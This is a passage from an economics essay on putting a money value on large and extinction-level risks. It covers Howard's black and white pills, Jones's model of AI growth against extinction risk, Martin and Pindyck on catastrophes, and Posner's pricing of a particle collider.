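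The results for large risks still extrapolate far from an elasticity measured on small ones. The $2.6 trillion figure assumes that the elasticity stays at one while a person's wealth grows 43-million-fold. If w0 is $60,000, the compensation for a 10 per cent risk can be anywhere from $5.7 million to infinity, depending on which elasticity is chosen from within the range of published estimates. The formula can show that the linear price is too low for a risk of that size, but it cannot give a reliable price.

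### Howard's black pill and white pill

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer and a founder of decision analysis, found a cut-off of this kind forty years before Hammitt's paper. His 1980 article *On Making Life and Death Decisions* was reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson 1984). Howard imagined a black pill that kills instantly and painlessly with probability p, and asked how much a person would want to be paid to swallow it.

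His example is a 25-year-old man who can spend $20,000 a year above bare survival and expects to live another 46.2 years. The man would need 2 per cent more consumption to make up for a life 1 per cent shorter. He is averse enough to gambles that he would be roughly indifferent between his present position and an even chance of $17,000 or $26,000 a year for life. The interest rate is 5 per cent, and he uses any payment to buy an annuity, which is an income for life.

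For small risks the man demands $2.43 million per statistical life, in the prices of the time, so he would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $243. The rate stays nearly constant up to a risk of about 1 in 100 and then climbs. It becomes infinite at a risk of 10.3 per cent, so no amount of money could persuade him to play Russian roulette, which carries a risk of 1 in 6.

Howard used an exponential utility function scaled so that immediate death is −1 and life with unlimited wealth is 0. The man's present prospects have an expected utility of −0.103. If he swallows the pill for unlimited money, his expected utility is −p, where p is the chance that the pill kills him, so he refuses whenever p is above 0.103. The cut-off is this high partly because he might die young anyway, which gives him less to lose. If he were certain to live for exactly 46.2 more years, his present prospects would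 have a utility of −e^(−20,000/6,000), where $6,000 is his risk tolerance, and the cut-off would be only 0.036.

The white pill removes a risk the man already faces, such as a dangerous operation. He can give up only his consumption above bare survival, so he would pay at most $363,000, the price of an annuity of $20,000 a year, even to escape certain death. In Howard's model, someone can therefore refuse every offer for their life and still have only a limited sum to spend on saving it. Critics of putting a money value on life had often treated those two facts as a contradiction.

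Howard defined the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, partly to discourage people from applying the small-risk rate to large risks. He considered a price per micromort valid up to about 1,000 micromorts, or a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. He also calculated that the man would require $13,000 to accept an extra 250 micromorts in every remaining year of his life, about the risk from cars in America at the time. To accept double his risk of death in every year, which some people compared to heavy smoking, the man would require $212,000, or an extra $12,400 a year for life.

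The model also reveals a weakness in the evidence on elasticity. When Howard raised the man's consumption from $20,000 to $30,000, he raised the man's risk tolerance in the same proportion, as if describing a different, richer person. The small-risk rate then rose in that proportion too, an elasticity of one. If the same man becomes richer and his risk tolerance doesn't change, the rate rises much faster. Comparing rich and poor people could therefore yield an elasticity of one even if each person had a cut-off.

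### Compensation through economic growth

No one could pay large cash sums to all of humanity, because money buys only what people produce. But a technology that endangers everyone could compensate them by making them richer. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied when society should accept a risk of extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) in return for faster growth. The numbers below come from the working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*.

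In his simplest model, society chooses how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. Each year raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk δ of killing everyone. To keep the calculation simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once. Survivors then consume the same amount forever. Expected utility is proportional to:

e^(−δT)·u(c), where c = c0·e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of survival, and c0 is consumption today. Running the AI slightly longer costs δ·u(c) in lost survival and gains g·c·u′(c) in extra consumption. Society should stop when the two are equal, which means when:

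u(c)/[c·u′(c)] = g/δ

The left-hand side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. A VSL of $10 million spread over forty remaining years is $250,000 a year, which is about six times average consumption of about $40,000. This multiple rises as society gets richer if utility is logarithmic or levels off faster, and the shape of the utility function determines how soon the multiple reaches g/δ.

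Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and kills everyone with a probability of 1 per cent a year, a figure he describes as made up. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, and society should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With logarithmic utility, which has no ceiling, that takes forty years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the ratio is 5. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so society should not run the AI at all.

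The answer is very different when utility has a ceiling, as it does for any relative risk aversion above one. At a relative risk aversion of 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. At 3, it stops after 2.4 years, with a 2 per cent chance of extinction.

In this model, the income elasticity of the value of a year of life equals relative risk aversion plus one-sixth at today's consumption. The elasticity is therefore about 1.2 with logarithmic utility, the case that accepts a one-in-three risk, and about 2.2 and 3.2 in the two cautious cases. Most comparisons of richer and poorer people find low elasticities, which favour logarithmic utility, but studies of one population over time find higher ones, which favour the cautious cases. The studies over time are closer to Jones's question because they follow people as they become richer,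 but other changes in the same years may have inflated their estimates.

### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

In a richer version of the model, society faces the extinction risk once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. Jones calculates the largest risk worth accepting if AI raises growth to 10 per cent, or if it immediately makes consumption infinite, an extreme form of what some call a singularity. He then repeats the calculations assuming AI also halves the death rate.

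| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If relative risk aversion is one or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer utility functions with a ceiling.

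The cut-offs for infinite consumption follow the same logic as r*. At a relative risk aversion of 2, today's consumption provides six-sevenths of the maximum utility, so unlimited wealth could compensate for a risk of at most one in seven. But ordinary growth would close half of the gap to the maximum anyway, once future years are discounted, which lowers the cut-off to one in fourteen, or 7.1 per cent. At a relative risk aversion of 3, the gap is one-thirteenth of the maximum and ordinary growth closes two-thirds of it, so the cut-off is 2.6 per cent.

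Without ordinary growth, the cut-offs would be 14 and 8 per cent. Howard's was 10 per cent, and Hammitt's formula with $2 million of lifetime wealth gives 18 and 9.5 per cent at elasticities of two and three. These figures are not three separate measurements, and they are close because all three models assume that utility has a ceiling and that the VSL is five to seven times a person's lifetime resources.

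The possibility of growth without AI also matters in the simpler model, where consumption stops rising once society turns the AI off. An online commentary on the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds 2 per cent growth outside the years of AI use. This cuts the best period of use from 37 years to 15 in one of its cases, and to zero in another.

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because they avoid the ceiling. An extra year of life adds a whole year's utility, whereas extra consumption adds less and less to the utility of each year. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent lowers the discount rate in Jones's model from 2 to 1.5 per cent. A constant stream of utility is then worth a third more, which is enough by itself to justify a 25 per cent risk (1 − 1.5/2). Growth adds only a few percentage points to that figure in the last two rows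 of the table.

Giving more weight to the future strengthens this effect. Jones lowers the discount rate to 0.55 per cent without AI and 0.05 per cent if AI halves the death rate. At a relative risk aversion of 2, if AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 per cent.

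That last result depends on a total utilitarian view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. The steady-state population doubles, so a planner who counts every life equally would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction. People alive today might not accept that risk, since much of the gain goes to people not yet born.

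### Whether one person can consent for everyone

Howard's man decides about his own life, whereas Jones's planner decides for everyone. In *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, the blogger harsimony calls the assumption that society can decide collectively "a big if". Jones points out that people would disagree. Poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they should be more willing to gamble than rich people or people who are very averse to risk.

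Even if everyone has the same utility function, people with different levels of consumption want to run the AI for very different lengths of time. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an annual extinction risk of 1 per cent and growth of 10 per cent, an American with average consumption of $40,000 wants to run it for 4.5 years. Someone who consumes $20,000 wants to run it for 11 years and accepts an 11 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who consumes more than about $63,000 a year does not want to run it at all. Running it for the average person's 4.5 years exposes that group to a 4 per cent risk of death for which the growth does not compensate them.

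These calculations also assume that everybody's consumption grows at 10 per cent. A person with average consumption would accept an annual risk of 1 per cent only if their own consumption grew at 6 per cent or more. If the owners of AI companies receive most of the gains, many people would bear the risk while their consumption grew much more slowly than that.

Using one utility function for the whole world causes a worse problem. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the function that fits the average American assigns negative utility to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year. At 3, the threshold is about $11,100. Billions of people live on less than that and plainly prefer life to death. Jones fitted the function to American data and does not apply it to these people, but a planner deciding for humanity has to include them.

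Age also matters, but the model's constant death rate of 1 per cent gives everyone another hundred years on average, whether they are 8 or 80. In reality, an old person would lose fewer years in an extinction than a child would, and might not live long enough to benefit from slow medical progress.

Jones also notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. Many people consider extinction worse, and counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. According to Stanford GSB Insights' *What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise* (2024), he does not regard his results as predictions or recommendations. He later examined the opposite case, paying to lower the risk, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025).

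Howard rejected the idea of a representative person. When someone at a conference asked how he would combine the values of people with different ages and incomes, he replied, "That's precisely what I would not do." In his class exercises, people's small-risk values had ranged from $1 million to $50 million. He held that nobody may impose a large risk on another person without consent, and he proposed legal rules to enforce this. People would be entitled to a court order against any risk to themselves that they priced at more than about $10, which was roughly four micromorts for the man in his example. Anyone who created a smaller but more than trifling risk would have to buy insurance that paid the victim's estate.

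Howard expected some people to refuse to sell their consent, so he proposed that a developer buy options in several towns and build in one where everyone agreed. Neither of his remedies works for an extinction risk, because every town would be in range and no insurer or heir would survive. Under his rule, one person's refusal could stop a project that endangered everyone, even if billions of poorer people would gladly accept the risk.

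## Adding the price up over the whole population

Extinction would kill everyone, so the price of an extinction risk is the sum of what each person would pay to remove it, or would demand for bearing it. The usual shortcut is to multiply the VSL by the number of people alive. With a VSL of $10 million and about 8.2 billion people, that gives $82 quadrillion.

The World Bank put the world's output in 2024 at about $111 trillion, so $82 quadrillion is about 740 years of output at that level. It is also about 137 times the world's net worth, which the McKinsey Global Institute put at roughly $600 trillion for the same year. Even the lowest of the 26 VSL estimates behind EPA's default figure, $1.34 million, gives $11 quadrillion, or 18 times the world's net worth.

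### One VSL for rich and poor

The $10 million figure comes from American evidence, and most people are much poorer than Americans. American output per person was about $84,500 in 2024, so the American VSL is about 118 times that. If the income elasticity is 1, the VSL is proportional to income, so the ratio is the same in every country and the average VSL worldwide is about $1.6 million. The sum for everyone then falls to about $13 quadrillion, which is 118 years of world output and 22 times the world's net worth.

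The table below shows the sum at other elasticities for a simplified world, in which 1.4 billion people live in countries with output of $50,000 a person and 6.8 billion in countries with output of $6,000 a person. These round numbers add up to roughly the world's real population and output.

| Income elasticity | VSL at $50,000 | VSL at $6,000 | Sum for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (one VSL for all) | $10 million | $10 million | $82 quadrillion |
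| 0.5 | $7.7 million | $2.7 million | $29 quadrillion |
| 1 | $5.9 million | $710,000 | $13 quadrillion |
| 1.5 | $4.6 million | $190,000 | $7.7 quadrillion |

Even the smallest of these sums is about 13 times the world's net worth, so scaling to income doesn't make the total affordable. But it does give more weight to the deaths of richer people. At an elasticity of 1, the richer group, which is 17 per cent of the population, accounts for 63 per cent of the sum.

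People have long disagreed about whether to use one VSL for rich and poor. In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2023) tries to settle the question for American regulation. Supporters of a single VSL argue that it treats people as equals and takes harm to the poor as seriously as harm to the rich. Opponents reply that poor people are willing to pay less for safety and should not have to buy more of it than they want.

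According to Sunstein, whether a single VSL helps poor people depends on who pays. In most of his examples, poor people have a VSL of $1 million and rich people $20 million, and the government uses $10 million for everyone. If the government funds safety programmes, the single VSL helps poor communities, because the government values a risk reduction at $100 when they would have paid only $10 for it. If the government requires safer cars and buyers bear the whole cost, poor buyers lose, because they may have to pay $100 for the same reduction. A rule that protects construction workers entirely at richer people's expense helps the workers.

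With air pollution, whether poor people gain or lose depends on how both the costs and the benefits are shared. They lose if they pay 49 per cent of an $800 million cost and receive 2 per cent of a $1 billion benefit. They gain if they pay 51 per cent of a $100 million cost and receive 98 per cent of a $2 billion benefit.

Removing an extinction risk lowers everyone's chance of death by the same amount, so the only question is how to divide the cost. Someone in a country with output of $2,000 a person has a proportional VSL of about $237,000, and would pay about 24 cents for a reduction of 1 in a million. A single VSL of $10 million would imply a charge of $10 a head, about forty times what that person would pay. If rich countries paid the whole bill, using a single VSL would not harm that person.

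To estimate what people would pay, an analyst should therefore scale the VSL to income. Giving every life the same money value is a moral judgement. It may be right, but the total is then no longer a sum of what people would pay.

### Why the number of people is not the cause

It is tempting to blame the enormous sum on the enormous population, but the population cancels out. Write N for the number of people, V for the VSL and y for output per person. The sum divided by total output is:

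(N × V) / (N × y) = V / y

In a world of 1,000 people with American incomes, the sum would be only $10 billion, but that would still be 118 years of their output. The ratio is the same for one person. A VSL of $10 million is about five times what a worker on the median American wage earns in forty years, and about 52 times the net worth of the median American household. That net worth was about $192,900 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances.

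Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, encounter the problem for a single country. They set the VSL at seven times a person's lifetime consumption, in the middle of the published range. At that value, the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the $800 trillion they give as the present value of American output over the next forty years. Divided among about 330 million people, that is a VSL of roughly $9 million per person and a share of output of roughly $2.4 million, which is the same ratio.

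Martin and Pindyck also expect that a person would pay much more than the VSL to avoid certain death. Willingness to pay cannot be that high, because the amount would be more than seven times everything the person will ever consume. A person could, however, demand that much as compensation for accepting certain death, since compensation demanded has no such limit.

Multiplying the VSL by the population goes wrong because of the size of each person's risk change. It applies a constant rate to a risk change of 1, from certain death to certain survival, for every person. Most of the evidence for that rate concerns risks of about 1 in 10,000 or less.

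When the change in risk is small, the total payment is affordable however many people it covers. At a VSL of $10 million, each person would pay $10 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in a million. For all 8.2 billion people, that comes to $82 billion, less than a thousandth of world output.

The next table scales the VSL to income with an elasticity of 1 and applies the working test for large risk reductions. The last two columns differ in whether people pay out of one year's output or forty years' output.

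| Risk reduction for everyone | Linear price, average person | Linear price, world | Payment from one year's output | Payment from forty years' output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $1.60 | $13 billion | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $160 | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,600 | $13 trillion | $12 trillion | $13 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $16,000 | $131 trillion | $77 trillion | $129 trillion |
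| 1 in 10 | $160,000 | $1,310 trillion | $111 trillion | $1,140 trillion |

For one person, the choice between those two columns depends on whether anyone will lend against future wages. Humanity has no outside lender, so it can spend forty years' output on a threat only over forty years. If it had to remove a threat within a year, it could spend only that year's output and whatever stocks it could put to use, so the fourth column is the relevant one for an urgent risk. Even that column overstates what humanity could spend, because people would still need some of the year's output for food.

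The absence of outsiders also limits how much money can be raised to remove a risk. Suppose each of the 82,000 people in a town faces a one-in-ten risk of death. The expected number of deaths is 8,200, the same as for a one-in-a-million risk to everyone on Earth, and the linear price at $10 million per statistical life is again $82 billion. The townspeople could not raise that sum. If they were Americans with a VSL of $10 million, they would pay between $60,000 and $787,000 each, or $5 billion to $65 billion in total, depending on whether they could draw on one year's income or a lifetime's earnings. But the rest of the world could cover the whole $82 billion for about $10 a head. When the entire world faces a one-in-ten risk, everyone is in the townspeople's position and there are no outsiders to contribute.

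### What changes when nobody survives

People in the town could also leave their savings to someone elsewhere. In the two-state model, the loss from dying is u(w) − v(w), where v(w) is the value of the money left behind. Extinction leaves no heirs, so v(w) falls to zero and the loss grows. Someone who cares about their heirs should therefore pay more to remove an extinction risk than a private risk of the same size.

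Losing the value of the bequest alone raises the VSL only slightly. In the first example of the two-state model, the person has a 1 per cent chance of dying this year, and the gap in utility between living and dying is 9.92 million units. Suppose this person would leave $500,000 and values each dollar of it at 0.2 units. Without heirs, the gap widens by 100,000 units, and the VSL rises from $10 million to about $10.1 million.

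Parents would pay to protect their children as well as themselves, but a value of statistical life (VSL) estimated from workplace accidents omits what they would pay for their children, because the worker's children survive the accident. Adding a separate VSL for each child counts the child's own interest in living but still omits the parents' interest in the child's survival.

Martin and Pindyck built a method for events that kill many people, and heirs play an important part in it. They look for the cut in a living person's wealth that would be as bad for society as that person's death. Let s be the VSL as a multiple of wealth, where wealth means lifetime consumption. When the risk of death is low, the formula for the VSL becomes:

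s·w = [u(w) − v(w)] / u′(w)

Rearranging it gives:

v(w) = u(w) − s·w·u′(w)

With a relative risk aversion of 2, u(w) is −1/w and u′(w) is 1/w². If s is 7, v(w) is −8/w, which is the utility of living on one-eighth of the original wealth. Each death is therefore as bad as an 87.5 per cent cut in one person's consumption.

If an event kills a fraction f of the population, average utility falls from −1/w to −(1 + 7f)/w. Cutting everyone's consumption to 1/(1 + 7f) of its old level would be equally bad, so that is the largest cut society would accept to prevent the event if it were otherwise certain.

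For an event that kills 5 per cent of people, roughly the toll of the 1918 influenza in Europe and the United States, the payment is 26 per cent of consumption and the linear price is 35 per cent (7 × 5). For a toll of 10 per cent, the payment is 41 per cent and the linear price is 70 per cent. Extended to a toll of 100 per cent, the formula gives a payment of 87.5 per cent, while the linear price is 700 per cent, or seven times everything people will ever consume.

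The last of these payments isn't valid, because v(w) in this model is the value of a dead person's wealth to whoever receives it next. The assumption that someone receives it suits pandemics, since survivors' consumption hardly fell after the 1918 influenza, but after an extinction nobody receives anything. The model then shows only that people cannot pay more than they have.

Even after the correction for the size of the death toll, people would pay a lot to avert large risks. Martin and Pindyck estimate that people would give up around 10 per cent of consumption every year to end the threat of a pandemic that strikes every fifty years on average and kills about 4 per cent of the population. If the VSL is only two or three times lifetime consumption, their estimates are still 4 to 9 per cent, depending on how risky they assume the world to be. For the United States in 2018, that range was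 $0.5 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year, when the entire budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion.

Extinction also removes everyone who could receive compensation. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a law article on lawsuits to stop the Large Hadron Collider, applies American accident law to extinction. The law generally awards nothing for death itself, but it compensates relatives for their loss and estates for any pain the victim felt before dying. If everyone dies instantly and at the same time, nobody feels pain and no relatives survive, so the damages may be zero.

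Johnson treats this result as another reason to distrust cost-benefit analysis of the end of the world. The result is a stronger objection to measuring the harm afterwards. It doesn't apply to the VSL, because people state their price while they are still alive and have something to lose.

Anyone who wanted to impose an extinction risk would therefore have to pay in advance, and only extra goods, such as those from faster economic growth, could compensate everyone at once. The total would also be infinite if even one person would refuse any sum, however large.

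### One budget for every catastrophe

People have to pay for protection against every threat out of the same income, so pricing each threat separately and adding up the results overstates what they would pay for protection against them all. Martin and Pindyck (2015) calculate the size of this overstatement in *Averting Catastrophes*.

In the paper's simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to strike at the same future date, and each halves consumption. Consumption is 1 today and 1/4 after both strike. With a relative risk aversion of 2 and no discounting, utility at each date is minus one divided by consumption, so welfare is −1 − 4 = −5.

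Averting one catastrophe leaves future consumption at 1/2 and welfare at −3 before any payment. If society gives up a fraction w of its consumption at both dates, welfare becomes −3/(1 − w), which falls back to −5 when w is 0.4. Averting both gives −2/(1 − w), which reaches −5 when w is 0.6. Society would therefore pay up to 40 per cent of its consumption to avert either catastrophe alone and up to 60 per cent to avert both, which is less than the 80 per cent given by adding the separate payments.

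This can reverse the advice from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose society faces two catastrophes, and averting each one costs 35 per cent of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because society would pay up to 40 per cent for it. But society does best to avert only one. Welfare is −4.62 if it averts one and −4.73 if it averts both, because the second payment comes out of a smaller income.

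For any relative risk aversion η (the Greek letter eta) above 1, the payment for averting a whole set of catastrophes follows from the payments for averting each one:

(1 − w_all)^(1−η) − 1 = the sum of [(1 − w_i)^(1−η) − 1]

Martin and Pindyck apply this rule to seven threats that strike at random and can recur. They convert deaths into lost consumption by treating the death of 1 per cent of people as a 5 per cent fall in everyone's consumption. They describe the inputs as rough, and for threats such as nuclear terrorism they rely on other authors' subjective estimates. The table shows the share of consumption that society would permanently give up to avert each threat.

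| Threat | Relative risk aversion of 2 | Relative risk aversion of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 8.6% | 14.1% |
| Bioterrorism | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Sum of the seven payments | 46.3% | 90.7% |
| Payment to avert all seven | 33.9% | 44.2% |

Applying the rule to the values above the last figure gives 43.0 per cent, so the published 44.2 per cent may contain a small error. With either figure, the simple sum is about twice the true payment. At a relative risk aversion of 2, society should avert five of the seven threats and leave the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe but leave bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. In both cases, each threat it leaves would have passed a cost-benefit test if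 considered alone.

Small projects can cause the same trouble if there are enough of them. When averting each threat is worth 2 per cent of consumption and costs 1.5 per cent, society should stop after averting 17 threats if relative risk aversion is 2, and after six if it is 4.

None of the seven threats kills everyone, but the same limit applies to extinction risks. Suppose there are ten threats, each giving every person a 1 in 100 chance of death. By the working test, people who could pay only out of one year's output would give up 69 per cent of it to remove any one threat. The ten payments add up to nearly seven years' output, but people would pay at most one year's output to remove all ten threats. If they could pay out of forty years' output, the ten payments would add up to only about 14 per cent more than they would pay to remove all ten together.

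### Posner's price for a particle collider

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, used a price on human extinction to evaluate the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had considered a remote possibility that its collisions would create a "strangelet", a particle that might convert all the matter it touched until the Earth was a dense ball about 100 metres across.

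Posner began with economists' VSL estimates of around $5 million, but cut the figure to $50,000 for risks below 1 in a million. He multiplied this by 6 billion people to get $300 trillion, then doubled the total as a crude allowance for people not yet born. That put the price of extinction at $600 trillion, or about $500 trillion after discounting over the collider's ten-year life.

He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, or 1 in a million over ten years, so the risk cost $500 million. Building and running the collider cost $1.7 billion. For the scientific and technological benefits he chose $250 million a year, a figure he admitted to plucking out of the air, which came to $2.1 billion after discounting. The calculation was then:

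$2.1 billion − $1.7 billion − $0.5 billion = −$0.1 billion

By this calculation, the collider was not worth running. The weakest step is the hundredfold cut in the value of a life. In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) finds none of Posner's three arguments for this cut persuasive.

Posner first argued that the studies behind the VSL don't cover such small risks. Parson replies that they could hardly do so, since the sums involved would be a few dollars or less, and that missing evidence is no reason to lower the figure. Posner also argued that people tend to ignore tiny risks. But people often exaggerate risks they find unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreadful, and a strangelet is all three. Finally, Posner reasoned that because the rate changes for large risks, it might also change for tiny ones. Parson points out that in models where the rate changes for large risks,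 such as Howard's, it is constant for risks below about 1 in 1,000.

A person should pay less to avoid a smaller risk, and the VSL already accounts for that. At $5 million per statistical life, avoiding a risk of 1 in 10 million is worth 50 cents. Posner's cut reduces this to half a cent. It also creates a sudden drop at 1 in a million, where avoiding a risk slightly above the line is worth about $5 and avoiding one slightly below it is worth about 5 cents.

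Elsewhere in the book, the cliff led Posner to price the deaths of a quarter of humanity at five times the deaths of everyone. He put the cost of an asteroid strike that would kill everyone at $600 trillion, using a lower value per life because he took the strike's annual probability to be below 1 in a million. A smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people was more likely, so he valued those lives at $2 million each, for a total of $3 quadrillion.

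Posner used yet another value per life in a talk about the book, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* He valued the lives lost in a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans at $7 million each, or $700 trillion, and added $300 trillion for pain and suffering, for a total of $1 quadrillion. The federal government was spending about $2 billion a year on research to prevent such an attack. Posner divided this spending by the $1 quadrillion loss and inferred that the government was acting as if the annual chance of an attack were 1 in 500,000. He thought the true chance was much higher, and that the country was therefore spending too little.

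The verdict on the collider was also easy to reverse. Johnson raised the annual benefits from $250 million to $350 million and lowered the value of a life from $50,000 to $35,000, which turned Posner's loss of $100 million into a gain of $1.1 billion. He seems to have left out Posner's doubling for future people. With the doubling, the gain is about $950 million, and either of his changes alone would have reversed the verdict. Parson reversed it by using a lower estimate of the probability, without changing the value of a life.

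The next table shows the cost of the strangelet risk over the collider's ten years, discounted as in Posner's calculation. The second probability is Posner's, and the first, third and fourth are upper bounds from the safety reviews by teams at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The right-hand column uses $5 million a life and leaves out future people. On Posner's figures, the collider was worth $400 million before counting the risk, so it passes a cost-benefit test wherever the risk costs less than that.

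| Annual probability of disaster | Cost of the risk at $50,000 a life, doubled | Cost of the risk at $5 million a life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500,000 | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $500 million | $25 billion |
| 1 in 500 million | $10 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 500 billion | $10,000 | $500,000 |

Here, the range of values for a life changes the cost of the risk by a factor of 50, while the range of probabilities changes it by a factor of a million, so a better estimate of the VSL could not have settled the question. Parson adds that the probabilities were loosely defined upper bounds, and that later work strengthened the theoretical case that the disaster was impossible.

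Such prices can still help when the probability implied by current spending is far from the estimated one. For the smaller asteroid, Posner divided annual spending of about $4 million by a loss of $3 quadrillion. The spending would match the expected loss only if the annual probability of impact were roughly 1 in 800 million. The estimated probability was about 1 in 250,000, more than 3,000 times as high. No plausible change to the value of a life would close that gap, and Parson accepts Posner's conclusion that governments should spend more on asteroids.

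### Whether the odds can change the value of a life

Johnson's deeper objection to the $50,000 figure was that the value of a life cannot depend on the probability of losing it, because "dead is dead". He imagined a peach with a one in a billion chance of carrying a lethal germ. The peach is either contaminated or it isn't, and anyone it kills is just as dead as if the odds had been one in three. He concluded that demanding disproportionately less money for smaller risks only shows that people are irrational about risk.

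He therefore went back to the usual $5 million per life, multiplied it by 6 billion people and got $30 quadrillion. He then also counted future people, at $129,000 for each year of life over the five billion years before the Sun destroys the Earth, and got $3.87 septillion (a septillion is a 1 followed by 24 zeros). He decided that cost-benefit analysis was little help.

Johnson is right to reject the hundredfold cut, but for the wrong reason. The VSL is an exchange rate between money and risk. In the two-state model, it equals the loss from dying divided by the value of a dollar.

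"Dead is dead" fairly describes the loss from dying, which doesn't depend on the probability of death. But the value of a dollar depends on the person's chance of living to spend it and on how many dollars they have left. When the change in risk is tiny, the payment is tiny too, so neither the chance of survival nor the person's remaining wealth changes appreciably. The payment per unit of risk is then constant, so Posner had no grounds for cutting it.

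When the risk change is large, the value of a dollar changes a great deal. Someone with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million would pay almost the full linear price to remove a risk of 1 in 10,000, but less than half of it to remove a risk of 1 in 100. These choices are consistent, because the person values survival equally in both cases and pays a smaller share for the larger reduction only because they run short of money.

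The peach shows the same thing. At $5 million per statistical life, a person would pay half a cent to avoid a one in a billion chance of death. For a one in three chance, the same rate gives a price of $1.67 million, which most people don't have. The person has to decide what to pay before finding out whether the germ is there, so they have only the odds to go on.

The same distinction explains when Johnson's $30 quadrillion is harmless. With p standing for the probability of extinction, an analyst can multiply in either order:

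p × (N × V) = N × (p × V)

The left-hand side starts from a loss of $30 quadrillion, which nobody could pay. The right-hand side starts from what each person would pay to remove the risk. For an annual risk of 1 in 10 million, that is 50 cents each, or $3 billion a year for 6 billion people. They could afford this, though if the VSL were scaled to income, poorer people would pay less than 50 cents and the total would be smaller. At a risk of 1 in 10, the two sides are still equal, but the right-hand side now implies a payment of $500,000 per person, which is more than people would pay.

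## Checking the model against what people have paid

Economists fitted the model to small risks, so the amounts it gives for large risk reductions are only predictions of what people would pay. For someone with $60,000 and a VSL of $10 million, Hammitt's formula predicts a payment of $48,600 to remove a 1 in 100 risk of dying this year. Wage studies can't test this prediction, because few jobs are dangerous enough. Even in logging, one of the deadliest occupations in the United States, only about 1 worker in 1,000 dies on the job each year. The other evidence comes from surveys, household finances and the COVID-19 pandemic, and all of it is indirect.

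### Survey answers that ignore the size of the risk

Surveys can ask about risks of any size, but respondents often offer much the same amount for a large reduction as for a small one. When a risk reduction is tiny, doubling it should almost double the payment. Someone who would pay $50 to cut their risk by 1 in 100,000 should pay nearly $100 for a cut of 2 in 100,000. If they offer $60 instead, their first answer implies a VSL of $5 million and their second implies $3 million.

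Economists call this failure scope insensitivity. Answers pass a weak test if they rise at all with the size of the risk reduction, and a strong test if they rise almost in proportion to it. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, cite a 2011 review of 405 VSL studies in which fewer than 20 per cent passed even the weak test.

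Scope insensitivity makes answers about large risks ambiguous. The two-state model predicts that payments will grow more slowly than the risk reductions they buy when those reductions are large, because people run short of money, but confused respondents produce the same pattern. If someone offers $5,000 to remove a 1 in 100 risk, that may be all they can afford, or they may have picked a sum that sounded reasonable and would have offered the same to remove a 1 in 1,000 risk.

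One problem is that a chance of 1 in 100,000 means little to most people. In one experiment, people understood cancer risks of around 1 in 100 better than risks of 1 in 1,000, and remembered them better three weeks later. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues therefore propose asking what people would pay for risk reductions measured in per cent, then calculating the VSL from the answers. Dividing the payment by the reduction would underestimate the VSL, so they correct for this.

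Suppose a person's payment rises by a for each extra unit of risk reduction, by b for each extra unit of baseline risk, and by m for each extra dollar of wealth. For a simple risk of death, the correction becomes:

VSL = (a + b) / (1 − m)

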